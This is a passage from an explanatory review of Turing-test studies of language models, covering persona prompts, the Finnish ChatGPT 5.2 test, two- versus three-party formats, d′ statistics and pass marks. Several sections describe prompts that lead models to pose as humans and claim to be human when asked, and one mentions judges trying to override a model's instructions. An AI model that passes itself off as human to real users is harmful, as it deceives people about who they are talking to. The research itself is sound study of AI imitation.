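Both language models passed again. GPT-5's win rate was above half by a margin that was just statistically significant, while LLaMa's was not significantly above half. In the five-minute games with online participants, LLaMa had won 65% and ELIZA 27%, so both did worse in the longer games, although either drop could be due to chance. This experiment did not include the basic prompt, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5 would have needed the persona to pass.

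A still newer model, ChatGPT 5.2, took a three-party test in Finnish in May 2026. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, had preregistered the prediction that it would fail. Finnish makes up a small share of language models' training text, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the formal written language. The researchers also expected Finns to be hard to fool because many use AI.

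Thirty-six people finished the experiment, each acting simultaneously as a judge in one game and a witness in another. The judge typed a question, saw a human's answer and the model's answer side by side, and said which was the human's. Judges had to do this at least three times before giving a final verdict, and asked an average of about five questions. There was no time limit, and games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. Seventeen final verdicts were correct, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. The model passed by the standard the researchers had set in advance, partly because judges tended to take colloquial Finnish as a sign that the writer was human.

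This is weaker evidence than the American results. Of the 33 judges who reached a decision, 52% were right, but with so few judges the confidence interval runs from about 34% to 69%. The experiment also had no weak program like ELIZA to test whether the judges could catch a poor imitator. The software gave the model the length of the human's answer so that it could match it. Segersven and Henttonen say this kept judges from relying on an accident of the set-up, but they accept that it may have helped the model.

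### Does the pass belong to the model?

The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73%. Since people wrote the prompt, a sceptic can say that they deserve part of the credit for the pass. Jones and Bergen disagree, for these reasons:

- Every AI system needs some kind of programming or instruction. ELIZA's behaviour also comes from rules that a person wrote.
- A language model with no prompt would fail for a trivial reason, such as admitting that it is an AI.
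- Developers could train a model to behave in the same way without a prompt, and this would not change the conclusion much.

These are good reasons for saying that a machine passed. Turing asked whether a computer could play the game well with "an appropriate programme", and a prompt can reasonably count as part of the program. But they don't fully answer the sceptic. The basic prompt explained the game and told the model to convince the judge that it was human, which ruled out the trivial failure, yet GPT-4.5 still lost nearly two thirds of its games with that prompt. The persona prompt mainly added a description of a person judges would find convincing.

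Jones and Bergen accept that this gap is significant and infer that even very capable models could not easily work out for themselves what behaviour would seem human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models can appear human-like but may be worse at working out "what it would take to appear human-like".

Segersven and Henttonen also object that researchers who write a persona draw on their own knowledge of the culture and of language models, so nobody can tell how much of the performance came from the model. Results are also hard to compare if every team writes its own persona. In the Finnish experiment, the researchers therefore described the study to the model and asked it to suggest a prompt that would make a language model a credible imitator. They used its answer, adding only the instruction about length.

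The prompt the model produced describes a Finnish student or working adult aged 18 to 35 who is chatting casually. It recommends short replies, incomplete sentences, small hesitations and occasional memory lapses, and it warns against lists, balanced arguments and constant friendly approval. If a judge asks, the imitator should claim to be human. The aim is to seem like a credible ordinary person, "not to appear intelligent or helpful", in the researchers' translation.

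This closely resembles the American persona prompt, so it weakens, but doesn't remove, Bergen's doubt about whether models can work out how to seem human. The researchers still had to ask for a prompt as a separate step, and they did not test whether the model would have passed without one. ChatGPT 5.2 may also have learned which prompts work from people who had already written about them.

Someone worried about impostors online can ignore the dispute, because anyone who wants to deceive people can write or copy a persona prompt. Someone who wants a proxy for general intelligence can't ignore it so easily, because GPT-4.5 beat the undergraduates with the persona prompt but failed against them with the other prompt, even though its underlying abilities were the same.

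### A measure of humanlikeness

Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test measures humanlikeness, or how closely a witness matches what a judge expects of a person, and does not measure intelligence directly. They suggest that the two were harder to separate in 1950, when a machine's lack of intelligence would have given it away, so Turing imagined judges asking about poetry, arithmetic and chess. Computers now do many intellectual tasks better than people, and a witness who knows too much may look like a machine. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models were winning by making mistakes as a human would, not by showing off their knowledge.

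The lowest scores support this reading even more clearly than the highest. GPT-4o can write essays and computer programs, while ELIZA matches keywords and swaps pronouns. Yet GPT-4o with the basic prompt did no better than ELIZA, and GPT-4.5 with the basic prompt did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. A test that can't separate these programs is a bad test of general intelligence. A test of humanlikeness could easily give these results, because helpful, well-informed, tidy replies sound like an AI, whereas ELIZA's odd remarks do not.

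The judges' questions also fit this reading, since they tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of the games. If more questions had tested these, the test might have measured something closer to what Turing had in mind.

Jones and Bergen say that tricks can't fully explain the models' success. To pass a three-party test, a machine has to seem more human than the real person in the other window in about half of its games. A model might fail because of something superficial, such as its punctuation, but it could not win with slang alone. This seems right. Although the persona told the model how to write, the model still had to produce relevant replies to whatever the judge typed, which no early chatbot could do. Passing is therefore evidence of a considerable ability to converse, even if the model also needed a change of style to succeed.

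Earlier work also suggests that imitation and competence are largely separate. In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues (2022) used 25,650 small tests with 1,126 human judges to measure how well AI systems could pass for people in six tasks, including captioning pictures, associating words and holding a conversation. A system's success at imitation correlated only minimally with its score on standard measures of AI performance. Most of these systems were much weaker than today's, and several tasks were narrow, so the result may not apply to long conversations with current models. It is consistent, though, with GPT-4o's tie with ELIZA.

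Segersven and Henttonen prefer a more specific version of this reading, in which the game tests whether someone can pass as a member of a particular social world. Sociologists have used it this way for two decades, with people as the imitators. In one Finnish study, even second-generation Finnish Somalis found it hard to pass as majority Finns. In an experiment with rock climbers, a language model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. On this view, a model may pass in one community and fail in another, so there is no single result to report. The approach is useful to sociologists, but it lacks the breadth that made the test attractive as a sign of AGI.

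### One piece of evidence for general intelligence

Some researchers count the result as evidence that AGI has arrived. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that current language models have general intelligence by reasonable standards. Leon Bergen, one of the four authors, is not the Bergen who ran the Turing test.

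They start from the usual informal definition of AGI and reject several stricter demands. No individual person is perfect or good at everything, so a machine need not be either. Nor does it have to work like a human brain or surpass people. According to Erika Johnson, who described the argument for the University of California, they sort the evidence into three levels:

| Level | What it requires |
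|---|---|
| Turing test | Basic literacy and adequate conversation |
| Expert | Gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs |

They judged that the leading models had already reached the first two levels. They did not require the third for general intelligence, because few people reach it.

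Chen and colleagues compare their method with the way we judge other people, whose understanding we infer from behaviour, conversation and problem solving alone. In their words, "No single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates." Their argument would lose very little without the Turing test, the easiest of the three levels, because a system that solves PhD-level problems in several fields has shown more breadth and depth than one that has chatted for five minutes. Someone can therefore agree with them about AGI and with Jones and Bergen about what the Turing test measures.

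Philosophers raised objections in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post about the *Nature* article. Daniel Story thought that the article's standard shifted. The article defines general intelligence by what humans can do, but it answers the objection that this includes controlling a body by arguing that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent. Story wrote that such an alien might well be intelligent without being able to do almost everything that a human can.

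Tim Maudlin objected that behaviour alone is not enough to show intelligence, since a large enough lookup table like Block's would behave the same way as an intelligent machine. He thinks it matters how a machine produces its answers. In a grocery store, a quick look is usually enough to tell that a piece of fruit grew on a plant. If you learned that many people had been making convincing fake fruit, you would be right to stop relying on that. Similarly, Maudlin argues, we can reasonably infer intelligence from a person's conversation without making the same inference about a computer.

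The comparison to a fake apple suits the Turing test, because developers have trained language models on human writing and researchers have prompted them to seem human. It works less well against the expert level. A fake apple can look right and still be useless as food, but a correct solution to a new problem is useful however the machine found it. Maudlin also writes that language models prove that an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being larger than the universe. This assumes that the models are unintelligent, which the two sides dispute.

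### Two kinds of judge

Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, thinks it is a mistake to ask whether language models have passed "the" Turing test, because there are only various tests like Turing's (*Has AI Succeeded?*, 2026). He would rather ask whether a system has consistently passed many such tests with many judges. He also denies that passing is a property of the machine. He compares it to winning a televised cooking contest, where the result depends on the judges' tastes as well as the food.

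Rapaport thinks language models have passed the test with "credulous" judges but not with "incredulous" ones. A credulous judge is an ordinary person having a friendly conversation, who can't tell the machine from a human or isn't interested in doing so. An incredulous judge is an AI expert who probes aggressively for abilities that intelligence requires. Rapaport worries less about whether the models are intelligent than about people trusting what they write because it sounds intelligent.

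Few of the judges in the *Proceedings* study were experts, but they knew that one of the witnesses was a machine and were trying to identify it. Their failure to do so is therefore more informative than the trust of someone who reads an AI's answer in a search engine and never wonders whether it is right.

Rapaport lists 18 requirements for human-like intelligence, including initiative, planning, revising beliefs, caring about truth and having a model of the world. He thinks that language models lack many of the 18. Parts of the list already look dated. He writes that language models are "reactive only" and that there is no evidence that they can make plans for themselves to carry out, yet Chen and colleagues could point to coding agents that draft features and fix bugs on their own once a user has set them a task. Rapaport anticipated this. He says that the models' abilities advance almost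 daily and that the list sets goals for research, not things that machines will never do.

Rapaport's incredulous judge also changes the purpose of the game. Turing's judge has to find the human, so the machine only has to do as well as the person it is up against. Rapaport's judge is an expert who compares the machine with an "ideally" intelligent human who has most or all of the abilities on the list. The machine must, for example, notice its own biases and overcome them without help, which Rapaport admits is a problem for humans too. An ordinary human witness might well fail this test.

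## How do the rules change the result?

The same machine can do well in a Turing test under one set of rules and badly under another. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, tried this with Llama 3.2 1B, a model several hundred times smaller than the LLaMa model that passed in San Diego. They gave it the same persona prompt in both versions:

- In the simple version, 41 people each chatted with a single partner for two minutes, for a flat fee of $0.50, and then said whether it was a human or an AI. Eighteen of them (44%) were right.
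- In the enhanced version, 31 judges talked to the model and a real person side by side for five minutes. Both the judge and the person earned a $0.50 bonus if the judge was right. Twenty-two judges (71%) were.

If passing means that judges do no better than chance, the model passed the first test and failed the second. Rahimov and colleagues conclude that researchers should make the Turing test harder instead of abandoning it. But they changed the number of witnesses, the time and the pay all at once, and added a quiz to screen out inattentive people, so their results can't show which change mattered.

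### One witness or two

In a two-party test, the result depends both on how well the judge can tell people from machines and on how readily the judge says "human". Suppose a judge can't tell them apart but says "human" 70% of the time. A machine then scores 70%, which looks impressive, but real people would also score 70% with this judge. In a three-party test, the same judge has to pick one witness as the human, so a readiness to say "human" makes no difference. The judge can only guess, and the machine wins 50% of its games.

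A suspicious judge causes the opposite error. If the judge is just as bad at telling machines from people but says "human" only 30% of the time, the machine scores 30% in a two-party test. It seems to have failed, even though the judge couldn't distinguish it from a person.

Judges in three-party tests can also be biased, for example towards the window on the left. Researchers can cancel this out by putting the machine on a random side in each game, as Rahimov and colleagues did.

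Sensitivity (d′) separates a judge's ability from this kind of bias. Imagine that each witness leaves the judge with an overall impression of how human it seems, and that these impressions form one bell curve for people and another for machines. d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. In a two-party test, the judge sets a cut-off and says "human" to every witness above it. A more trusting judge has a lower cut-off, which raises the scores of people and machines alike but leaves the distance between the curves unchanged. Researchers can work out that distance from the two scores:

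d′ = z(share of people called human) − z(share of machines called human)

Here z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 70% becomes about 0.52. For the polite judge, d′ is 0.52 − 0.52 = 0.

A judge in a three-party test needs no cut-off and simply picks the witness who seems more human. The gap between two impressions varies more than a single impression does, by a factor of √2, so

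accuracy = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a point. If d′ is 1, accuracy is Φ(0.71), or about 76%, and the machine wins the other 24% of games. If d′ is 0, accuracy is 50%. The formula assumes that both curves have the same spread and that the judge's impressions of the two witnesses are independent.

The 71% accuracy that Rahimov and colleagues found with two witnesses corresponds to a d′ of about 0.78. Judges with the same sensitivity would call the model human 56% of the time, as they did in the simple version, if they called about 82% of real people human. The change of format could therefore explain the whole difference, even if the longer time and the bonus helped nobody. Nobody can check this, because every partner in the simple version was secretly the AI, so there is no score for real people.

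Two-party tests have advantages. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, chose this format because it is easier to run and because a machine's score doesn't depend on how human a competing person seems. It is also closer to life online, where people meet strangers without a real person for comparison. But a two-party score means little unless the same judges have also judged real people.

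### What the two-party studies found

The largest two-party study was an online game that AI21 Labs ran in 2023. *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 1.5 million people played it in the first month. Each player chatted for two minutes with either another player or a language model and then guessed which it was. Players had 20 seconds to write each message of up to 100 characters, so each side usually sent only four or five messages.

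The company gave its bots names, jobs and personalities. Some made spelling mistakes or refused to answer factual questions, and some left the chat if the player was offensive.

Players guessed correctly in 68% of games, which Jannai and colleagues compare with Turing's forecast of no more than 70% after five minutes. But the overall rate depends on how many of the partners were bots. Players were right 73% of the time about people and 60% of the time about bots, which implies that roughly 40% of partners were bots. Someone who answered "human" every time would therefore have been right in about 60% of games. It is more useful to compare how often players called each kind of partner human, which was 73% for people and 40% for bots.

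Jones and Bergen's 2024 experiment was smaller but better controlled. Its 500 participants each played a single five-minute game. The language models had a persona prompt much like the one in the later experiments. Judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time, GPT-3.5 50%, ELIZA 22% and real people 67%.

Jones and Bergen decided in advance that GPT-4 would pass if its score was not significantly different from 50% and ELIZA's was significantly lower. By that standard, GPT-4 passed. But real people scored significantly higher than GPT-4, so the judges could tell the two apart to some extent, despite the paper's title.

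The table shows estimates from the two formulas of how often the judges in these studies would have picked the human if they had seen both witnesses side by side.

| Machine | Machine called human | People called human | d′ | Expected accuracy with two witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2024) | 54% | 67% | 0.34 | 59% |
| GPT-3.5 (2024) | 50% | 67% | 0.44 | 62% |
| Bots in *Human or Not?* | 40% | 73% | 0.87 | 73% |
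| ELIZA (2024) | 22% | 67% | 1.21 | 80% |

These estimates are rough because they treat many judges with different cut-offs as one judge. The estimate for ELIZA is still close to the later result from the five-minute three-party games, where judges picked the human over ELIZA 77% of the time.

Judges' beliefs about how many witnesses are machines also affect the result. In the 2024 experiment, Jones and Bergen assigned judges at random to one of four kinds of witness, three of which were machines. About a quarter of the witnesses were human, but judges called nearly half of all witnesses human. If the judges had been more suspicious and called only half of the real people human, but had been just as good at telling GPT-4 from a person, they would have called GPT-4 human about 37% of the time, and it would probably have failed. In a three-party test, judges know that exactly one of the two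 witnesses is a machine. Jones and Bergen give this as one of their reasons for switching to three parties in their later experiments.

### Three-party tests that caught the machine

Before those later experiments, judges in three-party tests had usually identified the language model. Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues ran the clearest example at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand (*The Imitation Game According To Turing*, 2025). Each judge had two laptops, one connected to GPT-4-Turbo and the other to a person in another room. Judges could take as long as they liked before labelling one laptop "COMPUTER" and the other "HUMAN". They identified the machine in 36 of 37 games (97%).

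Temtsin and colleagues also ran 37 games between a man and a woman, the comparison Turing proposed in 1950. Only 16 judges (43%) identified the man. A literal reading of Turing's criterion would therefore have required GPT-4-Turbo to fool judges in 57% of its games, more than the 50% most researchers now require. But 37 games are too few to estimate this threshold precisely, and the 95% confidence interval for the judges' accuracy runs from about 29% to 59%. Temtsin and colleagues found no significant difference between the judges' accuracy and chance, and suggest that future experimenters can save time by using 50% instead. This is a sensible shortcut, although their data don't show that the two standards are equal.

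Temtsin and colleagues ran the man–woman game because they believe that no earlier study had faithfully followed Turing's instructions. They object that previous experimenters took the five-minute limit from Turing's forecast, used a single witness, or scored the machine against a fixed percentage. Those experiments did differ from the 1950 game in these ways, but Turing later changed his instructions, so no experiment can follow all of them. In 1952 he described a test with one witness, and Temtsin and colleagues took their own rule against expert judges from that version.

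A test that follows Turing closely can also be unfair to the machine. The Canterbury prompt told GPT-4-Turbo to answer in "formal language" in no more than two sentences, but also to make frequent grammatical errors and leave out punctuation, which is an odd way for a student to chat. The prompt also told the model to wait before answering, which a language model can't do just by writing text. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, the software imposed the delay.

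GPT-4-Turbo may have failed as much because of this prompt as because of the stricter rules. With a basic prompt, GPT-4o won only 21% of its five-minute games, so judges could catch a model that wrote in the wrong style even in a short game. Temtsin and colleagues would not guess how long it would be before a machine had any chance of passing. The first three-party results for GPT-4.5 came out the same year.

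Ricardo Restrepo Echavarría reached a similar result with ChatGPT-4 in a much smaller three-party test. Rahimov and colleagues report that the test was run over WhatsApp in sessions of about seven minutes, and that judges identified the machine in nine of ten games. Guessing would produce at least nine correct answers about 1% of the time. This is good evidence that these judges could do better than chance, but ten games are too few to show by how much. The judges said, in effect, that they recognized the machine because it answered more intelligently than the person.

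Restrepo Echavarría also argued that nobody had previously carried out even a minimally serious Turing test. Giunti (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, rejects both this claim and the conclusion that ChatGPT-4 fails, arguing that Restrepo Echavarría's criteria for a serious test were too rigid. Giunti accepts two-party and three-party tests as long as each has a suitable pass mark. This is more reasonable than dismissing every two-party result, since those results are informative when they can be compared with a score for real people.

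### How long should a game last?

More time lets a judge ask more questions and check whether the answers are consistent. Rahimov and colleagues attribute the judges' 97% accuracy at Canterbury to the lack of a time limit. But Temtsin and colleagues found in their own analysis that the length of a game did not predict whether the judge was right.

That doesn't show that extra time is useless either, because the judges chose when to stop. People tend to stop once they feel sure, so easy games end early and hard ones go on, which could hide any benefit from extra questions. Also, only one judge misidentified GPT-4-Turbo, so longer games could hardly have improved accuracy against it. Games against the machine averaged about 14 minutes and man–woman games about 24, which suggests that judges found the man harder to detect.

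Researchers can better test how time affects the result by setting the time themselves. When Jones and Bergen made judges question both witnesses for the full 15 minutes, the models with the persona prompt still passed. But most judges would choose to take longer than five minutes. Only four of the 74 Canterbury games ended that quickly, and Temtsin and colleagues suggest that a limit of about 44 minutes would be almost the same as no limit.

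ChatGPT 5.2 passed the Finnish test without any time limit, but another rule may have helped it. Judges saw both answers to a question together, so they could not identify the machine by a suspiciously fast reply. But this also made the answers easy to compare, and judges recorded a provisional choice after each pair.

Segersven and Henttonen counted any choice made with the lowest level of confidence as undecided, and then calculated an identification ratio:

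(correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided)

A ratio of 1 means every choice was right, and a ratio of 0 means right and wrong choices were equal in number. Of the 178 provisional choices, 66 were right, 70 were wrong and 42 were undecided, for a ratio of −0.02. The ratio for the final verdicts was 0.03, so the judges did little better at the end of the game than during it.

With so few games, the model would have failed only if the judges had been right in at least 23 of the 33 decided verdicts, so it could have passed even against judges who were right two thirds of the time. Even so, Finnish judges are unlikely to identify ChatGPT 5.2 nearly every time, which is how often the Canterbury judges identified GPT-4-Turbo.

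### What are the players trying to do?

The human witness in a modern test is supposed to help the judge, as the woman was in Turing's original game. A machine can win more easily when the witness doesn't try to seem human.

In *Human or Not?*, every player was both judge and witness, and many amused themselves by pretending to be bots. Jannai and colleagues had expected some of this, so they didn't tell players what their partners had guessed, to deny them the satisfaction of having fooled someone. They suggest that a future version could penalise players whose partners mistake them for a bot. People who imitate bots lower the score for humans, which makes the bots look better by comparison. In a three-party test, a human witness who passed for a bot would make the machine win.

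Rahimov and colleagues tried to prevent this by giving judges and human witnesses separate instructions and paying both for a correct verdict. They criticise Jones and Bergen for offering no bonus and for having the same people alternate between the two roles over eight games, which they suggest could cause confusion. It may have, but those judges still usually recognised ELIZA as a machine. Jones and Bergen accept that higher stakes might make judges more accurate and recommend testing this. None of these studies varied only the payment, so its effect is unknown. Rahimov and colleagues admit that a bonus may also encourage people to guess strategically.

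The test could also require the human witness to lie. In the standard test, the machine has to pretend to be human, while the person can be honest. On one reading of Turing's paper, a man and a machine would both pretend to be women. Jones and Bergen think this would probably make the judge's task harder, since both witnesses would be lying. A pass would then show that the machine could pretend as well as a person could. The contest would be fairer, but the standard would be lower than matching someone who is telling the truth.

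### When the judge knows the person

Most judges in Turing tests question strangers, who could be almost anyone. Shared knowledge narrows the possibilities. Jones and Bergen's undergraduates could ask about campus slang or the best places for lunch, which may explain why they were more accurate than the online participants. GPT-4.5 still won 69% of its games against their fellow students.

The Personal Imitation Game relies much more on shared knowledge. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) designed it in *Who are you?* to test whether a machine can pass for a particular person. The judge knows that one of two players is a named friend and that the other is imitating that friend. All three have up to ten minutes in a shared chat room to discuss a set problem, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper.

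The researchers first had people play all the roles, in ten groups of three who knew one another well. If the judge was right, the judge and the real friend received $5 each; if not, the impersonator received $10. Judges were right in 17 of 30 rounds (57%), which is not significantly better than chance. Ordinary friends therefore fooled the judge in 43% of rounds, a result that might have seemed astonishing if a machine had achieved it.

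For the machine's games, the researchers built a system to impersonate one of their own team. It ran on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and could search an archive of 434,085 messages from his conversations between 2013 and 2024. The system also had his personality test results, notes on his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. Twenty of his friends and colleagues took part:

| Who played the author | Who imitated him | Result |
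|---|---|---|
| The AI | A friend | Judges chose the AI in 7 of 10 rounds |
| The author himself | The AI | Judges chose the author in 13 of 20 rounds |

Neither result differs significantly from chance. A significant result would have required at least nine rounds out of ten, or 15 out of 20. The 95% confidence intervals run from 40% to 89% for the AI against the author's friends, and from 43% to 82% for the author against the AI. Wellyanto and colleagues therefore offer it only as a hypothesis that the AI was better at imitating the author than his friends were, but not as good as the author himself.

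The order of play also causes problems, because the judges had already read the AI's messages in an earlier round before they compared it with the real author, and half of them had spent that round imitating him. The author also had to answer two chats at once, while a separate copy of the AI handled each chat. The system imitated only one man, so the results may not hold for anyone else.

The rules also helped the impersonators. They forbade questions that would easily expose most impersonators, human or machine, such as what the judge had given the friend for a birthday. But a friend who received a suspicious message would ask about just such shared memories, so the game is weak evidence of how the AI would do in that situation.

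Nobody told the judges that an AI was playing, either. When asked afterwards, six of the 20 participants said they had suspected it. The judges were deciding which player was their friend and, like the psychiatrists who interviewed PARRY, were not looking for a machine. A machine could seem perfectly human and still fail to convince them that it was their friend.

Wellyanto and colleagues compare their game with the Individual Turing Test, another 2026 study in which people ranked possible replies by how likely a particular person was to have written them. The AI's imitations did far better with judges who didn't know the person than with those who did. A machine that can pass as human may therefore still fail to pass as someone the judge knows.

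### Which pass mark?

Researchers have used three main pass marks: fooling 30% of judges, fooling 50% of judges, and being judged human as often as real people are. The table applies each one to the raw scores, ignoring sampling error.

| Machine | Witnesses | Machine's score | People's score | 30% | 50% | Parity with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bots in *Human or Not?* | one | 40% | 73% | pass | fail | fail |
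| GPT-4 (2024) | one | 54% | 67% | pass | pass | fail |
| GPT-4-Turbo at Canterbury | two | 3% | 97% | fail | fail | fail |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | two | 73% | 27% | pass | pass | pass |

The 30% mark comes from Turing's forecast, and the claim that Eugene Goostman passed rests on it. In a three-party test, judges correctly identify a machine that wins 30% of its games in the other 70%, so they can tell it from a person fairly well, with a d′ of about 0.74. Giunti points out that 30% is only 0.6 of the 50% that a perfect imitator would achieve. The mark is also low in practice, since ELIZA won 27% of its five-minute three-party games with online participants.

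Jones and Bergen adopted a 50% pass mark in 2024 because 30% seemed arbitrary to them and 50% means that judges do no better than chance. The Loebner Prize had also required a program to convince half the jury to win its silver medal. Giunti argues that the 50% mark is valid only in a three-party test, and the example of the polite judge shows why. With one witness, judges perform at chance if they say "human" equally often to people and machines, whether that is 30%, 50% or 70% of the time.

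Researchers still apply the 50% threshold to tests in which judges assess a single witness. *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test of AI systems that hold spoken conversations, has people listen to recorded dialogues and say whether one of the speakers is human. It treats a score above 50% as a sign that listeners can't distinguish the system from a person. But if listeners called real speakers human 80% of the time and the system human 55% of the time, they would be telling the two apart, with a d′ of about 0.72.

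A score above 50% does not by itself show that an experiment was run badly. Rahimov and colleagues argue that GPT-4's 54% in 2024 shows that Jones and Bergen ran theirs badly, because a machine should never do better than people. But the people in that experiment scored 67%, so GPT-4 did worse than they did.

Giunti therefore recommends parity for two-party tests, meaning that the machine should be judged human as often as people are. GPT-4 did not meet that standard in 2024, or in Jones and Bergen's earlier public test, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), where the best prompt scored 49.7% and people scored 66%. In a three-party test, parity means a score of 50%, because the person's and the machine's scores always add up to 100%.

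Parity is the best of the three marks for a single witness because it doesn't depend on how trusting the judges are. But if the people used for comparison pretend to be bots, as many players of *Human or Not?* did, their score falls, and a machine can match it without becoming more convincing.

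## How much depends on the people taking part?

The result of a Turing test depends on the judge and the human witness as well as the machine. The same machine scores higher when witnesses pretend to be bots, and it can score higher when judges waste their five minutes. Experiments with language models give some idea of how much the participants matter.

### What judges ask

Jones and Bergen classified what judges did in their five-minute three-party games. Many games fell into more than one category.

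| What the judge did | Share of games |
|---|---|
| Made small talk about the witness's activities, job or other personal details | 61% |
| Asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences | 50% |
| Asked directly whether the witness was human | 19% |
| Asked about the witness's situation, such as the weather or the game's screen | 13% |
| Tested knowledge or reasoning | 12% |

They then compared how often judges were right in each kind of game. Judges tended to do worst when they asked about the weather or human experiences. People have written a great deal about what it is like to be in love or to feel the wind on one's face, so a language model has plenty to imitate, even though a judge might expect a machine to struggle with these subjects.

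Judges did best when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words or random letters, or tried to override the model's instructions, but few did either. These messages may work because they are unlike the conversations the model was trained on. However, the judges chose their own approach, so the results don't show whether the messages themselves helped. Someone who thinks of trying to override a model's instructions may also be better at judging ordinary answers, and might have been right even after asking about the weather. Researchers would have to assign approaches to judges at random to find out.

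Judges also gave reasons for their verdicts, and they tended to be right when they picked a witness as the human because the witness didn't know something. One wrote, "They didn't know something that any AI should know." If a judge asks for a sum, as Turing's did, a witness's failure to do it may now be more informative than a correct answer. So even in the 12% of games that tested knowledge or reasoning, being good at either did not necessarily help a witness be judged human.

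### Why the students did better

The undergraduates in these games picked the human 61% of the time, while the online participants did so 47% of the time. The students were more accurate against all six combinations of machine and prompt, and a gap this large over about 1,000 games is unlikely to be luck.

Students set more logic and maths problems, while online participants more often asked about emotions or tried to get the witness to say something taboo. But this can't explain much of the gap, because for every approach but one, students were more accurate than online participants who used it.

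Jones and Bergen suggest that students share more background with one another, and another experiment offers some support for this. In *Judging the Judges*, Rathi, Bergen and Jones had 111 students play two-party games in which the witness was a fellow student, GPT-4o or ELIZA. Another 50 people from the same student pool then read transcripts of those games and gave their own verdicts. The live judges were right 64% of the time and the readers 60%, which is not a significant difference. In an earlier version, the readers came from a different population from the live judges and did 16 percentage points worse. Readers also agreed with the live judges more often when both were students (68% of cases, compared with 55%). We would expect this if people from the same background have similar ideas of how a person writes.

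The small gap between judges and readers fits poorly with Turing's comparison of the game to an oral examination. Live judges could follow up a suspicious answer and readers could not, yet this hardly helped the judges. Rathi and colleagues suggest that either the judges didn't know which questions to ask or language models now handle follow-up questions well enough.

The students may also have had an advantage against the persona prompt. They were about 21 on average and the online participants about 39, so the students probably knew better how young people who use slang really type. But this can't be the whole explanation either, since the students were also better at catching ELIZA.

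### Does it help to know about AI?

Jones and Bergen found that judges who said they knew a lot about language models, or who used chatbots often, were no more accurate than those who knew little or rarely used one. This held in both groups and again in the 15-minute games. Rathi and colleagues also found no effect of knowledge or experience among their readers.

This surprising result has some likely explanations. Knowing how a language model works is different from knowing how one writes when prompted to pose as a teenager. People who use chatbots every day mostly see an assistant's helpful, tidy style, which the persona prompt removes. They also get little practice at detection, because nobody tells them which strangers online were machines. The judges rated their own knowledge, and such ratings are often unreliable.

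Zhao and colleagues found a partial exception in their experiment with pairs of written answers, one from a person and one from GPT-5. Frequent chatbot users were better at picking out GPT-5's answer. GPT-5 had no instructions to imitate a person, so it may have written more like the assistant they knew. But frequent users were no better at picking out the human's answer, even though identifying one answer in a pair also identifies the other.

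Judges in general did better when they looked for the machine. Against GPT-5, their sensitivity (d′) was 0.77 when they had to pick the machine's answer and 0.27 when they had to pick the human's. In most three-party tests, judges have to pick the human. If the same difference exists in live chats, that instruction alone makes it easier for a machine to pass.

### Experts and training

Turing wanted a jury without experts, and researchers have mostly recruited students and online workers. Few experiments have tested expert or trained judges, and Jones and Bergen list both as future work.

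The best evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues' study of imitation in language and vision, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2026 and much larger than the 2022 version. It covers 72,191 small tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges. The judges usually saw one answer, such as a picture caption or a word association, and said whether a person or a machine had produced it.

Thirty-three of the judges were AI experts. They recognised machine answers more often than other judges did, but were no better at recognising human ones. Their advantage was probably real skill rather than greater suspicion, because they did not mistake people for machines significantly more often. However, a group of 33 is too small to rule out some extra suspicion.

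Training helped less. The researchers gave some judges a practice round in which they learned after each answer whether they had been right. These judges then did slightly better on the test than untrained ones, but none of the gains was statistically significant. In a task involving recordings of eye movements, for example, accuracy rose from 57.5% to 62%. The practice rounds were short, so longer training might still work. Practice without feedback seems not to help, since Rathi and colleagues' readers judged 50 transcripts each and did not improve.

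None of these experts or trained judges questioned a language model live for as long as they liked, which is the kind of test Dennett had in mind. So we don't know how well the strongest models would do against the strongest human judges.

### Machines as judges

A machine can also take the judge's place. Rathi and colleagues gave GPT-4o the transcripts that the students had read, and it was right only 49% of the time. They conclude that it is less sensitive than people to the difference between humans and machines. But GPT-4o called 81% of the witnesses human, when only about 36% were, so its accuracy says as much about its bias as about its ability. Sensitivity can be calculated from the same results:

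| Judge | People called human | Machines called human | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students in live games | 71% | 40% | 64% | 0.81 |
| Students reading transcripts | 73% | 47% | 60% | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o reading transcripts | 92% | 75% | 49% | 0.73 |

By this measure, GPT-4o distinguished humans from machines about as well as the students who read the same transcripts, but it labelled transcripts "human" far too often. The comparison is rough, because pooling many students with different cut-offs makes their sensitivity look a little lower than it is.

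AI models judging spoken conversation have had a similar problem. In *Human or Machine?*, nine models averaged 45% accuracy on recorded dialogues, compared with 73% for people, and several of the models classified most dialogues as human.

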